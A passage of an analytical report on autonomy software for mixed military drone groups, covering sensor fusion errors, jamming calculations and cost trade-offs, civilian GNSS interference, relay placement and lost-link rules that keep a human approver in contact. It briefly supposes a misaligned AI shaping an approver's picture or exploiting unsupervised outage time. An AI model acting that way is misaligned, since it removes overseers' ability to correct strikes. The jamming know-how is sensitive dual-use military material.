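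One remedy is to track the information the aircraft already share and remove it before merging their estimates. *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) notes that this usually takes a lot of computation. Covariance intersection takes less. It averages the precision of two estimates, whereas ordinary merging adds it up. If the two estimates are equally good measurements of a single quantity, the stated uncertainty stays the same, so repetition cannot create false confidence. But a second measurement that really is independent doesn't increase confidence either, which is why Li calls the method's estimates pessimistic.

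Habibi and Marques tried several merging rules with four simulated drones. Each drone kept a separate record of what it had seen since the last exchange and sent only that, to limit double counting. Without sharing, the information-gain planner's map error was 0.0403. Merging by Bayes' rule reduced it to 0.0011 when the drones had the longer of two communication ranges and kept a separate record for each neighbour. Under the same conditions, rules that averaged the drones' beliefs, including one inspired by covariance intersection, ended with errors of about 0.22. This is more than five times the error without sharing, and not much lower than the error of a map that gives every cell a probability of 0.5.

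A likely reason is that a drone with no information about a cell sends a value near 0.5, and averaging pulls a well-founded estimate back towards 0.5. The paper also warns that drones can converge on a map that is consistent but wrong, so agreement between drones doesn't show that the map is correct.

Careful records do not reveal every repeated error. If both sensor aircraft run the same recognition software, and it mistakes a certain kind of lorry for a launcher, the records will correctly list each detection as a new observation, but the second will add very little information. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends monitoring whether a system's errors match its stated uncertainty, and treating a persistent mismatch as a sign of some overlooked correlation, timing error or noise. This is good advice in a laboratory, but it may be hard to apply in a war, where often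 nobody learns what was really in the cell.

### What to send over a narrow link

A sensor aircraft can collect far more data than the relay can carry, especially if it records video, so software on the aircraft has to select what to send. *From Raw Data to Shared 3D Semantics* (2026) describes a cooperative search in which robots extract compact descriptions from what they sense and send updates when something relevant happens. This saves a lot of capacity, but a person who receives only "launcher, this position" can't check the description against the image.

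In *AC-DC* (Kee, Cannataro and Tzoumas, 2026), software on each robot decides which neighbour to contact, when, and which part of the robot's data to send. The robot stores the last data it received from each neighbour, along with short summaries of how much that data has since changed. It prioritises parts that have changed a lot or where it predicts a disagreement with a neighbour, and it weighs the expected benefit against the size of the message. If no exchange seems worthwhile, it can still request an update to data that has become too old.

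The main tests were simulated searches with 5 to 80 robots, in twelve combinations of area and team size, with 20 trials of each. They compared AC-DC with two existing methods that also work without a central station. On average, AC-DC left 27.5% less uncertainty over the course of the mission, while the other two methods sent 5.8 and 11.5 times as much data. An idealised central station with perfect information about the team still did much better. With 80 robots, its uncertainty score was 0.062, against 0.159 for AC-DC. The study measured the uncertainty left on the map and did not count targets found, so it is stronger evidence that AC-DC uses a narrow link efficiently than that it searches successfully.

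Sometimes a robot has to travel before it can report. Rossano, Lim and How (2026), in *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows*, have each robot weigh the trip to a place with a connection against the exploring it could do on the way. In simulation, this reduced total exploration time by up to 23% compared with existing strategies. A commander waiting for news might accept a slower search to get earlier reports, but the software will do the same only if its score includes the value of early reports.

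Any rule for selecting messages favours some kinds of information over others. Suppose a sensor aircraft has twelve detections and the link can carry three. If the software ranks them by how likely each is to be a launcher, it sends the top three. A bus parked beside one of those three ranks near the bottom and may never appear on the display.

### How a wrong picture can arise without intent

The autonomy stack now chooses where to look, what to merge and what to send. In the example group, each of these choices can go wrong even when the equipment works and the software's goals are sound.

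The planned strike route runs east, so the software searches mostly there, and the western cells keep their starting probability of 30%. One sensor aircraft sees a shape in the east that is 80% likely to be a launcher. It passes the detection to a second aircraft, which sends it back, and the software counts the same detection twice, raising the probability to 94%. The link is crowded by then, so the software sends the position and the 94% but leaves out the picture and the record of which aircraft saw what.

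The human approver receives a confident detection in the east and none in the west. The display would look the same if two aircraft had independently seen the launcher and the group had searched the west thoroughly. It would also look the same if a misaligned AI had arranged it. The approver could distinguish some of these cases by checking when the group last searched each cell and which observation each detection came from, but those records have to be sent over the same narrow link.

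## Deciding what to jam and when

The sensor aircraft's map of radio emitters can guide both a jammer and a route planner. But whether jamming works depends on conditions at the opponent's receiver, which the group usually cannot observe. So the software has to estimate whether a transmission will have any effect, decide whether that effect outweighs the drawbacks of transmitting, and then look for signs that it worked.

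### What happens at the receiver

A radio link fails when interference at the receiver is strong enough relative to the wanted signal, and the jammer does nothing to the transmitter. GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, a textbook excerpt, uses a drone's data link as an example. The jamming has to reach the ground station to cut the link down from the drone, and the drone itself to cut the commands going up.

Engineers compare the two signals with the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S. In free space, with equal bandwidths, it is

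J/S = (jammer power × jammer gain) / (sender power × sender gain) × (sender distance / jammer distance)²

Gain measures how strongly an antenna concentrates its power towards the receiver. Both distances are measured to the receiver, and they are squared because a signal spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance.

Suppose the jammer and the sender have equal power and gain, the sender is 4 km from the receiver and the jammer is 8 km away. The jamming-to-signal ratio at the receiver is (4/8)² = 0.25, or about −6 decibels (dB). If the sender moves to 1 km, the ratio falls to 1/64, or about −18 dB. To restore it to 0.25, the jammer would need 16 times the power or would have to fly to within 2 km of the receiver.

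According to JED, an electronic warfare trade journal, the jamming and the signal are equally strong at 0 dB, and a negative value usually means the jamming is ineffective. But the threshold depends on the receiver. In an exercise in *Objective 3.10*, a university course text, the receiver keeps working until the jamming is about 17 times as strong as the signal. The formula also ignores hills and buildings, so a planner that relies on it alone may predict that jamming will work when it won't.

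Radar behaves differently because its signal travels to the target and back. If an aircraft jamming a radar to protect itself halves its distance, the jamming at the radar becomes 4 times as strong but the aircraft's echo becomes 16 times as strong, so J/S falls to a quarter. At close enough range, the radar detects the aircraft despite the jamming, which is called burn-through. The software therefore has to distinguish radios from radars, because moving closer makes jamming more effective against a radio but less effective against a radar the jammer is hiding from.

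### From emission to response

When a sensor aircraft in the example group detects an emission near the strike route, the software first classifies it, for instance by comparing its frequency and timing with known types. It then judges how much the emitter matters. A radar that could guide a missile towards the strike aircraft matters more than a lorry driver's radio. Next it decides whether to avoid the emitter, listen to it, deceive it with false signals, or jam it. If it chooses to jam, it assigns an aircraft and then checks the effect.

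The choice of response depends on how sure the classification is and on what the planner counts as a cost. Say that jamming a hostile radar is worth 10 points, jamming a harmless transmitter costs 20, and flying around the emitter costs 2 whatever it turns out to be. If the probability that the emitter is hostile is p, jamming has an expected value of

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

This exceeds −2, the value of going around, only when p is above 0.6. Below that, the planner should avoid the emitter or take another look. If the developers forget to include the harm of jamming harmless transmitters, the value of jamming becomes 10p, which exceeds −2 at every probability. The software would then jam every emitter it met, even if its sensors and arithmetic were working correctly.

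The last step, checking whether the jamming worked, is difficult. A US Army course reprinted by TPUB tells radio operators never to shut down, or otherwise reveal that jamming is hurting them, unless ordered to, so an opponent who keeps transmitting may still have lost the link. An opponent may also go silent for reasons other than jamming. *Objective 3.10* recounts that some American crews in the first Gulf War broadcast "Magnum", the code word for launching a radar-homing missile, without firing one, and the radar operators usually stopped transmitting. Software that was jamming at the time might have wrongly attributed the silence to its own signal.

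### From threat libraries to learning systems

Older jamming systems match a signal against a database of known threats and use the countermeasure stored with it, as BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* explains. This works as long as radars and radios use the same few signals for years. In a software-defined radio or radar, a program generates the signal, so an update can change it. The database may then contain no match, or a close match with the wrong countermeasure.

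In the 2010s, DARPA funded two programmes to deal with unfamiliar signals. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures aimed to isolate an unknown radar signal among hostile, friendly and neutral ones, deduce the threat, generate a countermeasure and assess the result, all during the mission. DARPA wanted the aircraft to judge the result from changes in the radar's behaviour that it could observe over the air. *BLADE* applied the same idea to wireless communications, for which engineers had until then developed countermeasures by hand in a laboratory. Paul Tilghman, a DARPA programme manager, told AFCEA, a military communications association, that such systems would characterise an opponent's equipment and devise a countermeasure in real time.

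These statements describe the programmes' aims and don't include test results. BLADE is complete. The radar programme reached a third phase, in which BAE Systems planned to run readiness tests and work towards putting the technology on fighter aircraft.

One advantage of the library over a learning system is that people can inspect each stored response before the mission and remove any that might harm a friendly radio or a civilian service. Nobody has reviewed a response that a learning system invents in flight, so the limits on power, frequency and place have to come from somewhere other than the learned software.

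### Jamming learned in simulation

Most recent work on sharing targets among jammers uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that score well. In *Cooperative Jamming for Secure Air–Ground Integrated Networks*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a ground jammer and a jamming drone to disrupt a hostile drone's command link in a simulated area 140 m square. The drone could follow its target but had to save its battery, while the ground jammer had permanent power but could not move.

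They compared their method with seven others, including random control, each jammer working alone, a fixed flight path, and one central learner for both jammers. When the hostile drone stayed still, their method came very close to the best solution found by exhaustive search. The central learner reached the same solution more slowly, and a simpler method that stores its estimates in a table did not converge in the available training time.

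The jamming drone's score was

− (data rate of the hostile link) × (jamming power)^ψ

where ψ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the battery matters. At ψ = 0 power costs nothing, so the drone always transmits at full strength, as Jeon and colleagues point out. The formula has the opposite problem at ψ = 1. From any given position, reducing the power always improves the score, even though more of the hostile commands get through, so the best policy is to transmit as weakly as the settings allow. Whoever sets ψ therefore decides how hard the drone tries to jam.

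Jing, Peng and Chen (2025), in *Hierarchical cooperative jamming resource allocation scheme based on deep reinforcement learning*, simulated a larger contest between several jammers and a drone formation that takes orders from an early-warning aircraft. A command centre ranks the drones by threat and assigns jamming beams to them. Each jammer then chooses its own power without knowing what the others choose. The ranking is partly learned because the standard formula gives all distant drones nearly the same low score, so several jammers may pick the same one. Jing and colleagues report significant gains over existing schemes in jamming effect and in handling more aircraft.

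That threat formula uses an aircraft's distance, speed and heading, but not its type. This is harmless in a simulation where every target is hostile. On a real battlefield, a rescue helicopter flying fast towards the jammers would rank as a high threat unless an earlier step had excluded it.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic UAVs Cooperative Suppressive Jamming Method*, used an evolutionary search instead of learning to assign drones against radars that keep changing frequency. The search repeatedly varies and selects candidate plans. A drone that covers a quarter of a radar's frequency range will match the radar's frequency a quarter of the time, but with four times the power density it would have across the whole range. Several drones can divide the range between them, which is a good reason to jam as a group. In simulations, the method jammed effectively with less computation.

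None of these results shows how the methods would perform against real equipment. Jeon and colleagues assume that outside sensors supply the hostile drone's position, and they leave out the energy the jamming drone uses to fly. Their target doesn't know where the jammers are and never reacts to them. Jing and colleagues assume that a jammer can learn the J/S ratio at the opponent's receiver, which a careful opponent would conceal. As a fallback, they suggest watching for changes in how the target moves, but a drone may climb or change speed for other reasons.

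*From Simulation to Semi-Physical Validation*, a study of how radars can resist jamming, finds a similar weakness in its own field, where many learning studies assume an opponent with a fixed strategy. In a war, both sides adapt, so a policy that scores well against last month's radios may behave in ways the opponent has since begun to exploit.

### Costs that a planner can miss

Jeon and colleagues and Jing and colleagues both base their scores on the hostile link and the power the drone uses. Neither score subtracts anything for harm to friendly radios or bystanders, or for lost intelligence. This is a reasonable simplification in a study of jamming, but a planner for a mixed drone group that used either score would ignore those harms too.

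Jamming is likely to disrupt the group's own links first. If a strike aircraft is 4 km from the relay it is receiving and 1 km from one of the group's jammers, and both transmit with equal power and gain on the same frequency, J/S at the strike aircraft is (4/1)² = 16. That is 64 times the ratio of 0.25 at the opponent's receiver in the earlier example. Planners can separate the jamming from the group's links by frequency, by time or by pointing the jammer's antenna away, but each method restricts when and where the group can jam.

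*Cooperative Jamming and Relay Selection for Covert Communications Based on Reinforcement Learning* treats jamming as a balance to be learned, in which friendly jammers must disrupt a listener while sparing legitimate links. *Stealthy Malicious Interference Detection in UAV Formations* (2026) models an attacker who makes jamming resemble ordinary interference from other users of the spectrum. A group that loses a link may therefore be unable to tell whether an opponent, a civilian transmitter or one of its own jammers is responsible. Because the human approver's consent travels over the relay, software that decides when to jam may also control when the approver can get through.

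Jamming can also destroy a source of information. Each time an emitter transmits, the group's sensor aircraft can take new bearings on it and perhaps intercept messages. Once jamming starts, the opponent may change channel or stop transmitting. *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026) models part of this loss for a single learning jammer. When the opponent notices the jamming and changes channel, the jammer has to spend time finding it again. The model doesn't include the value of what the jammer might have learned by listening, which is harder to quantify.

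Jamming also exposes the jammer. *Graph Neural Networks for Jamming Source Localization* (2025) estimates a jammer's location from the pattern of disruption across a network, and lists physical neutralisation among the possible responses. Han and colleagues' planner subtracts a penalty for exposure from the benefit of jamming, and they recommend giving that penalty more weight when the radars are good at detecting drones. Someone still has to choose the weight. In the example group, which has only two jammers, losing one early might matter more than anything it achieved before then.

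### Aircraft and ships outside the fight

Jamming of satellite navigation reaches well beyond its target because the satellites are so much farther from receivers than the jammer is. Navigation satellites are about 20,000 km up. A jammer 20 km from an airliner is a thousand times closer, so at equal power and gain, J/S at the airliner is about a million. A jammer on a drone also has a more distant horizon than one on the ground, so it can reach more receivers that have nothing to do with the war.

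Jamming reports to IATA, the airline association, rose 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing, which feeds receivers false positions, rose 193%, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). Six countries around the Baltic told ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, that Russian interference had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025. In April it affected more than 27% of flights in the region, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*.

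The totals are uncertain, partly because pilots report only a fraction of what happens. ICAO's *GNSS Vulnerabilities Threats* (2026) presents monitoring data for December 2025 to May 2026 in which pilot reports equalled 2.6% to 8.1% of detected events each month. Some of the growth in reports could also come from crews learning to recognise interference. Provisional figures in IATA's *Safety Risk Assessment GNSS Interference* (2026) show only slightly more GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025 than in 2024.

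More interference doesn't necessarily lead to proportionally more accidents. Aircraft can fly safely without satellite navigation, according to the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, though it warns that the effects can extend well beyond conflict zones. The timing of an incident matters a great deal, because crews have less height and time to notice a false position during approach to landing. A quarter of the approximately 6,000 spoofing incidents that EASA counted in 2025 occurred during approach, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026).

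Ships find their position from the same satellite signals and broadcast it to other ships, so jamming near a port or a strait can mislead both a ship's own crew and the crews of nearby ships. The aviation counts do not include this harm.

These figures describe navigation interference in general and don't isolate jamming by drone groups, but they do show that a mission planner should account for bystanders. The planner can look up flight routes and shipping lanes beforehand and restrict jamming near them. The group's sensors may not detect those bystanders at all, because a navigation receiver doesn't transmit a signal that electronic support could pick up.

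### Machine speed and human release

The main argument for letting software start the jamming is speed. Lauren Barnes, an executive at L3Harris, which sells the Deceptor jamming payload, argues that speed and scale are decisive in the radio spectrum. She has a commercial interest, but her point about speed is sound. *Objective 3.10* notes that even Bluetooth changes frequency 1,600 times a second, which leaves about 0.6 milliseconds on each frequency. No person could approve every change a jammer makes to follow such a signal.

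But a person doesn't need to approve every change. Human release of electronic attack can mean approving the emitter, the area and the duration, then letting the software control frequency and timing. The argument from speed is strongest when a missile-guidance radar appears without warning and the aircraft has seconds to protect itself. It is much weaker when the sensor aircraft found the radar an hour ago and the strike plan already includes it.

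Classification errors strengthen the case for a human decision. Suppose the group detects 1,000 emitters in an hour, 20 of them hostile, and its software recognises 95% of the hostile ones but mistakes 2% of the others for hostile. It will mark 19 hostile emitters and about 20 harmless ones, so without a check around half of what it jams will be harmless. A person who reviewed only the marked emitters would face a decision about every 90 seconds. That is possible but leaves little time for each one, and a tired operator might approve them all.

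The US Army treats jamming as fires, and according to *Objective 3.10* joint doctrine does too. This supports controls like those on other weapons, though the legal status of jamming is a separate matter. A missed distress call or a lost aircraft may be permanent, even though jamming, unlike a missile, stops when the transmitter does. A sensible compromise is to let software jam at once in self-defence, within limits on frequency, place and duration that people set beforehand, and to require human approval for jamming that the group plans in advance.

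Planned jamming can also narrow the approver's choice of targets, just as a route can. Suppose each of the two launchers has its own radar protecting it, and it takes both jammers to suppress either radar. If the software sends both jammers east, only the eastern launcher is open to attack. To influence that choice, the approver would need to see both the eastern and western jamming plans before the jammers leave.

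## Placing relays and keeping the human link

The human approver receives jamming plans, and everything else, only if the relay is in the right place. The software that positions the relay has to keep the aircraft in contact with each other and with the ground as they move. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of this in detail, but the standard measures treat a link to a person the same as a link to another drone.

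### The group as a graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines joining some of them. Here the nodes are the aircraft and the ground station where the approver sits. A line joins two nodes if they can exchange messages directly.

If the ground station and the other seven aircraft in the example group can each reach only the relay, the graph is a star with the relay in the middle and eight nodes around it. The relay is then the only cut node, meaning the only node whose loss would split the network.

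A node's betweenness is the share of the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through it. The eight outer nodes make 28 pairs, and every path between them goes through the relay, so the relay's betweenness is 1.

If better radios let the seven aircraft reach each other directly, only the 7 paths to the ground station still need the relay, and its betweenness falls to 7/28, or 0.25. Despite its lower score, the relay is still a cut node and still carries every message between the approver and the group. A relay failure in the star isolates every node, but in this second network the aircraft can continue to work together with no person in contact.

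### Algebraic connectivity

Engineers use algebraic connectivity, a number that falls as links weaken and reaches zero when the network splits, so that the software can work out which way to move a relay before a link breaks. It can't work this out from a list of cut nodes.

They calculate it from the graph Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column for each node. The diagonal holds the number of links each node has. Every other entry is −1 if the two nodes share a link and 0 if they don't. For four nodes in a line, the Laplacian is

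```
 1  −1   0   0
−1   2  −1   0
 0  −1   2  −1
 0   0  −1   1
```

An eigenvalue of this matrix L is a number λ for which Lv = λv, where v is a list of numbers, one per node and not all zero. Because each row adds up to zero, the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second-smallest, called the algebraic connectivity, is above zero if and only if a path exists between every pair of nodes. *Graph-Theoretic Connectivity Control of Mobile Robot Networks* (Zavlanos, Egerstedt and Pappas, 2011) explains this result and reviews the main methods.

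The line's eigenvalues are 0, 2 − √2, 2 and 2 + √2, so its algebraic connectivity is 2 − √2, or about 0.59. Linking the two ends turns the line into a ring with eigenvalues 0, 2, 2 and 4, which raises the algebraic connectivity to 2. The ring stays connected after losing any one link or node, whereas losing any link splits the line.

The list v for the second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector, shows which link to strengthen first. For the line it is (1, 0.41, −0.41, −1). Strengthening a link raises the algebraic connectivity at a rate proportional to the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends. That difference is 0.83 for the middle link and 0.59 for each outer link, so strengthening the middle link raises the connectivity twice as fast.

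A network can have a fairly high algebraic connectivity and still have a cut node. The star's is 1, well above the line's 0.59, even though every link in the star runs through the relay. The 21 direct links between aircraft don't raise the value, because the ground station still has only one link. A second relay within reach of every other node would raise it to 2 and leave no cut node. Zavlanos and colleagues' review gives a useful rule for setting a target. If no link has a strength above 1, an algebraic connectivity above 1 means that no single broken link can split the network.

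### Moving the relays

In the model that Zavlanos and colleagues use, the strength of a link stays near 1 at short range and then drops rapidly towards zero as the aircraft move apart. A controller can therefore see a break coming. It repeats four steps:

1. It collects the aircraft's positions and estimates the strength of every link.
2. It builds the Laplacian from those strengths and calculates the algebraic connectivity and the Fiedler vector.
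3. It works out how each aircraft's next movement would change the algebraic connectivity.
4. It lets the aircraft get on with their jobs while the value stays above a chosen floor. If the value is about to drop below the floor, it moves the relays or restricts the other aircraft.

One version in the review treats disconnection as an obstacle, much as a robot treats a wall.

If radio links reach 10 km, one relay can keep a sensor aircraft in contact up to 20 km from the ground station by staying halfway between them. Beyond that distance, the relay cannot maintain both links, so the software has to hold the sensor aircraft back or give up one of the links.

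Aircraft sometimes need to drop a link to move apart. In the ring of four, dropping any one link is safe, but if two aircraft drop different links at once, the ring splits. The review describes an auction that prevents this. The robots bid to drop a link, and only the highest bidder may do so before the next auction.

Without a central computer, each aircraft has information mainly about its neighbours, while the algebraic connectivity depends on the whole network. Robots can estimate it by exchanging messages, but *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms* (2019) warns that this takes several rounds and that noise makes the estimate very brittle. Requiring a minimum number of neighbours for each aircraft is simpler but doesn't guarantee a connected network. *Optimization of Flying Ad Hoc Network Topology and Collaborative Path Planning* (2025) illustrates how every aircraft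 can have two neighbours while the group is split into two separate clusters. An autonomy stack that receives every aircraft's position avoids both problems, though the positions have to reach it over the links it is meant to preserve.

### How well the controllers work

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Maintenance and Recovery for Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, set a minimum algebraic connectivity of 0.1 and tested it on simulated teams of 4 to 12 robots. Their controller can go below the minimum, with a penalty, for instance to get around an obstacle. Once the network has split, algebraic connectivity stays at zero however far apart the robots are, so the controller can't use it to bring them back together. The researchers therefore added a second rule that pulls separated robots towards each other.

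When obstacles covered 20% of the area to cross, the teams stayed connected for an average of 95.8% to 100% of the time, depending on their size. With a similar planner that lacked the recovery rule, they were connected for 48.9% to 61.3% of the time. Staying connected may slow the work. In the ten-robot trials, 86% of the robots reached their goals, compared with 95% with the other planner, but results varied so much between layouts that the difference could be due to chance. When the goals were too far apart for the robots to reach them and stay linked, the robots stopped short.

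Wang and colleagues also flew eight tiny quadrotors in a 10 m by 6 m room. A central computer calculated all the movements, using a motion-tracking system and the exact positions of the obstacles. The flight is good evidence that the planner can steer real aircraft in real time, but it provides little evidence about whether the planner can maintain a weak radio link.

A strict rule against breaking links can also stop the group. Vangasse, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains*, simulated a leader that a person would steer, with two relays linking it to a fixed base. A script replaced the human operator, and line of sight stood in for the radio link. When the controller only prohibited breaking a link, nothing made the relays move, so the leader stopped at the edge of the first relay's view and did not reach the goal in any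 run. When the controller could break links at a penalty, the leader reached the goal, but robots strayed up to 40 cm outside a field of view with a range of 2 m.

Their solution combines the two rules by keeping the strict limit and adding a softer, tighter one, so that each relay starts moving before the strict limit applies. In the simpler of two simulations, this preserved every link in a tunnel and got the leader to the goal about as fast as the soft rule alone. In the other, which used more realistic flight software, the drones didn't follow commands exactly, and robots strayed up to 8 cm outside the field of view. The leader still has to stop when the chain is fully extended, whatever the operator commands.

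Long relay chains also take a lot of aircraft. *Multi-UAV Deployment in Obstacle-Cluttered Environments with LOS Connectivity* (2025) placed relays among obstacles in a simulated area 500 m square, with a communication range of 150 m. Reaching four targets took about eight relays on average, twice the number of searchers. Reaching eight targets took only about one more relay, because several searchers could share part of a chain. However, losing a shared relay can cut off several searchers at once.

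### Real radio links

In *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs*, McManus, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a drone network outdoors. They write that most research on controlling drone networks assumes idealised network conditions, whereas wind moves hovering aircraft and vibration affects the radios on board. A link in the planner's graph may therefore drop out and return during flight.

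Links also get worse long before they break. In flights for *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026), a drone connected a user on the ground to a satellite network. The user received about 90 megabits per second within 50 m of the drone and about 30 at 150 to 200 m, and lost the link beyond 200 m. An extra relay can help at the edge of a radio's range. *REALMS2* (2025), which used ground robots, found that placing a relay halfway along a 220 m link improved the bandwidth.

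If links fail at random, setting a minimum for the average algebraic connectivity can be misleading. Suppose each link in the four-node line works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The algebraic connectivity calculated from average link strengths is 0.9 × 0.59, or 0.53, only 10% below its value when every link works. But all three links work together only 0.9³, or 73%, of the time, so the group is split the other 27%. *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026) addresses this by also requiring a minimum reliability for each link.

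### What crosses the link to people

The relay carries video and approvals, as well as orders to recall an aircraft or abort a strike. Video takes far more capacity than a short message, so a weak link may still carry orders and approvals after the video has become useless. An approver could then still give approval without being able to see what has changed.

The network that McManus and colleagues built cuts each video frame into slices, passes them from drone to drone and displays each slice when it arrives, without reassembling the frame first. This avoids waiting for missing slices, but the picture may need to be interpreted with care because parts of it could come from different moments.

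A lost approval prevents a strike the approver wanted if the strike aircraft hold fire without consent, but a lost abort allows a strike the approver was trying to stop. Suppose the approver consents to a strike that will take four minutes to arrive, and after two minutes a bus stops beside the launcher. The same relay has to carry the new picture to the approver and the abort to the strike aircraft. Before the aircraft left, the approver could prevent the strike by withholding consent, but stopping it now depends on that relay link.

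An outage is safer if the approver's equipment has to keep renewing the consent and the strike aircraft turns back when the renewals stop. However, lost messages can then make the aircraft abandon a strike the approver still wanted. A four-minute flight with a renewal every 30 seconds needs eight renewals, and if each has a 0.98 probability of arriving, at least one will go missing on about 15% of flights. Turning back only after two consecutive renewals are missed would reduce that to less than 0.3% if the losses are independent, but the aircraft could then fly for a minute out of reach of an abort. Real outages often last longer than one message, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

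### When the link fails

People have to choose an aircraft's lost-link behaviour before they lose contact with it. The usual choices are these:

| Lost-link behaviour | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The aircraft comes back to where people can control it | A short outage can end the mission |
| Hold position | The aircraft can resume work when the link recovers | It uses up energy and may be exposed while it waits |
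| Continue the last order | The work goes on during the outage | The order may be out of date, and nobody can cancel it |
| Continue under wider delegated authority | The group can respond to events that the order did not cover | Software makes decisions that a person would otherwise make |

The best response to a lost link differs between roles. A sensor aircraft that continues its last search is unlikely to do much harm, while a strike aircraft that continues its last order may destroy a target the approver has just tried to spare. Returning may suit a relay, because flying towards the ground station can restore the link, but it may also take the relay out of reach of the aircraft farther forward. If a jammer's transmissions caused the outage, continuing its last order will prolong it.

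The software also needs a rule for deciding when a link has failed. If it waits only a few seconds, ordinary fluctuations will trigger the lost-link behaviour repeatedly. If it waits several minutes, an aircraft may spend that time following an order that nobody can change.

Relays such as the V-BAT in Oklahoma make outages less frequent, so their position helps determine how often the lost-link behaviour takes effect.

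### Relay placement and unsupervised time

Suppose the software can place the example group's relay in one of two positions for a 100-minute mission. The rear position keeps people in contact with the group for 98 minutes and would let the group complete 80 tasks if work never stopped. The forward position serves the aircraft better and would raise that to 85 tasks, but it keeps people in contact for only 90 minutes. The software scores each position by the predicted number of tasks completed.

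If the aircraft hold position during an outage, the expected totals are 0.98 × 80 = 78.4 tasks for the rear position and 0.90 × 85 = 76.5 for the forward one, so the software chooses the rear. If the aircraft may instead continue under wider authority, outages no longer reduce the number of tasks completed. The totals are then 80 and 85, so the software chooses the forward position, and time without supervision rises from 2 minutes to 10.

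When a group gains authority each time its link fails, the software that positions the relay influences how often the group acts unsupervised. Nobody intended this, since the developers asked for completed tasks and the commanders wanted the group to survive an outage. The effect could be stronger if the group works faster without waiting for approval, because an outage would then raise its score for completed tasks. A misaligned AI would be a greater concern, since it might pursue its unintended goals more easily when nobody could intervene.

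A floor on algebraic connectivity prevents this only if the graph includes the ground station. In the version of the example group where all eight aircraft can reach each other, the aircraft alone have an algebraic connectivity of 8, the highest possible value for eight nodes. A controller that counted only the aircraft would still measure 8 if they lost all contact with people. When the graph includes the ground station, losing contact with it lowers the value to zero. But with a floor that the controller may break in exchange for a penalty, like the one Wang and colleagues used, the software still decides when contact with people is worth giving up.

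A strong reply to these worries is that a group facing a capable opponent needs delegated authority to be useful at all. If every outage sends the aircraft home, the opponent can defeat the group with a jammer alone. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), an account of an experiment with American and Australian troops, notes that forces in Ukraine have become skilled at blocking the signals between drones and their pilots, and presents AI-powered swarms as a way around this. In peaceful settings, poor links also lead developers to move functions onto the vehicles. In the predecessor of *REALMS2*, a system for lunar exploration, communication delay stopped the rovers from connecting to a coordinating program at the ground station, so the developers gave each robot its own.

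The reply is right that the group needs some authority of its own, but that authority doesn't have to grow when the link fails. The team in the British Army experiment compared directing a swarm to giving orders to a soldier, who needs clear rules beforehand about what is and isn't allowed. People could give the group the same rules with or without a link. It might be free to search, move its relay and jam in self-defence at any time, but allowed to strike only targets a person has approved.

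Under those rules, the software in the example would still choose the forward position, because the group would keep searching during outages. The group would be unsupervised for the extra eight minutes but would gain no new permission to strike. A strike approved just before an outage would remain a problem, because the approver could not abort it until the relay regained contact.

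## How one planner trades the roles against each other

A planner that directs the whole example group has to place the sensors, jammers, relay and strike aircraft together, and what each one contributes depends on where the others go. The usual mathematics of task assignment leaves out this dependence. In Joshi and colleagues' version, every pairing of an aircraft with a task has a cost, each task goes to exactly one aircraft, and no aircraft gets a task it lacks the equipment for. The planner looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost. Because the total is a plain sum, the cost of sending a jammer to a radar is the same whatever the strike aircraft are doing.

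In a mixed group, jamming a radar may be worth nothing unless a strike aircraft passes while the jamming lasts. It does harm if it drowns out the relay just as the human approver's consent is due. A planner can allow for this by adding terms for pairs of tasks:

score = (values of single tasks) + (bonuses and penalties for pairs of tasks)

The planner would add a bonus when one aircraft jams a radar while another flies past it, and a penalty when one aircraft jams the frequency another is using to relay. If each of the eight aircraft has five possible tasks, there are 40 values for single assignments and 700 terms for pairs of assignments. Most of the pair terms will be zero, but someone has to work out which ones aren't. A strike that needs a sensor, a jammer and the relay at once requires further terms for groups of three or more.

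The number of possible plans also grows quickly with the number of tasks each aircraft does. If each of the eight aircraft does one of its five tasks, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, possible plans, which a computer can check one by one. If each does three of its five tasks in some order, there are about 168 trillion.

The roles don't share a unit. Software can score sensing by information gain, in bits, and jamming by the data rate of the opponent's link. To combine the scores, someone has to decide how many bits of information are worth a given drop in that data rate, and there is no natural answer.

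### An auction that creates relay tasks

For relays, researchers at MIT found a practical way to plan without checking every combination. Ponda (2012), in *Robust Distributed Planning Strategies for Autonomous Multi-Agent Teams*, describes their algorithm, CBBA with Relays. CBBA, the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm, is an auction in which aircraft bid for tasks and exchange their bids to settle conflicts. The extended version repeats these steps:

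1. Each aircraft bids for the tasks that suit it best. A bid is the task's value, reduced for lateness and travel.
2. The aircraft compare bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder.
3. The winner of each task uses the other aircraft's announced plans to predict the network at the moment the task starts. It checks whether it would have a path to the base station.
4. If it wouldn't, it creates relay tasks at positions that would close the gap and offers them in the next auction.
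5. If no aircraft takes a relay task, the software deletes it. The aircraft that needed the relay may then drop its own task and not bid for it again.

The process ends when every task in the plan has a path to the base station.

Step 5 involves chance, because two aircraft with distant tasks may each need the other as a relay. If both drop their tasks at once, both tasks are lost. If each decides at random, one will probably drop its task first and can then relay for the other.

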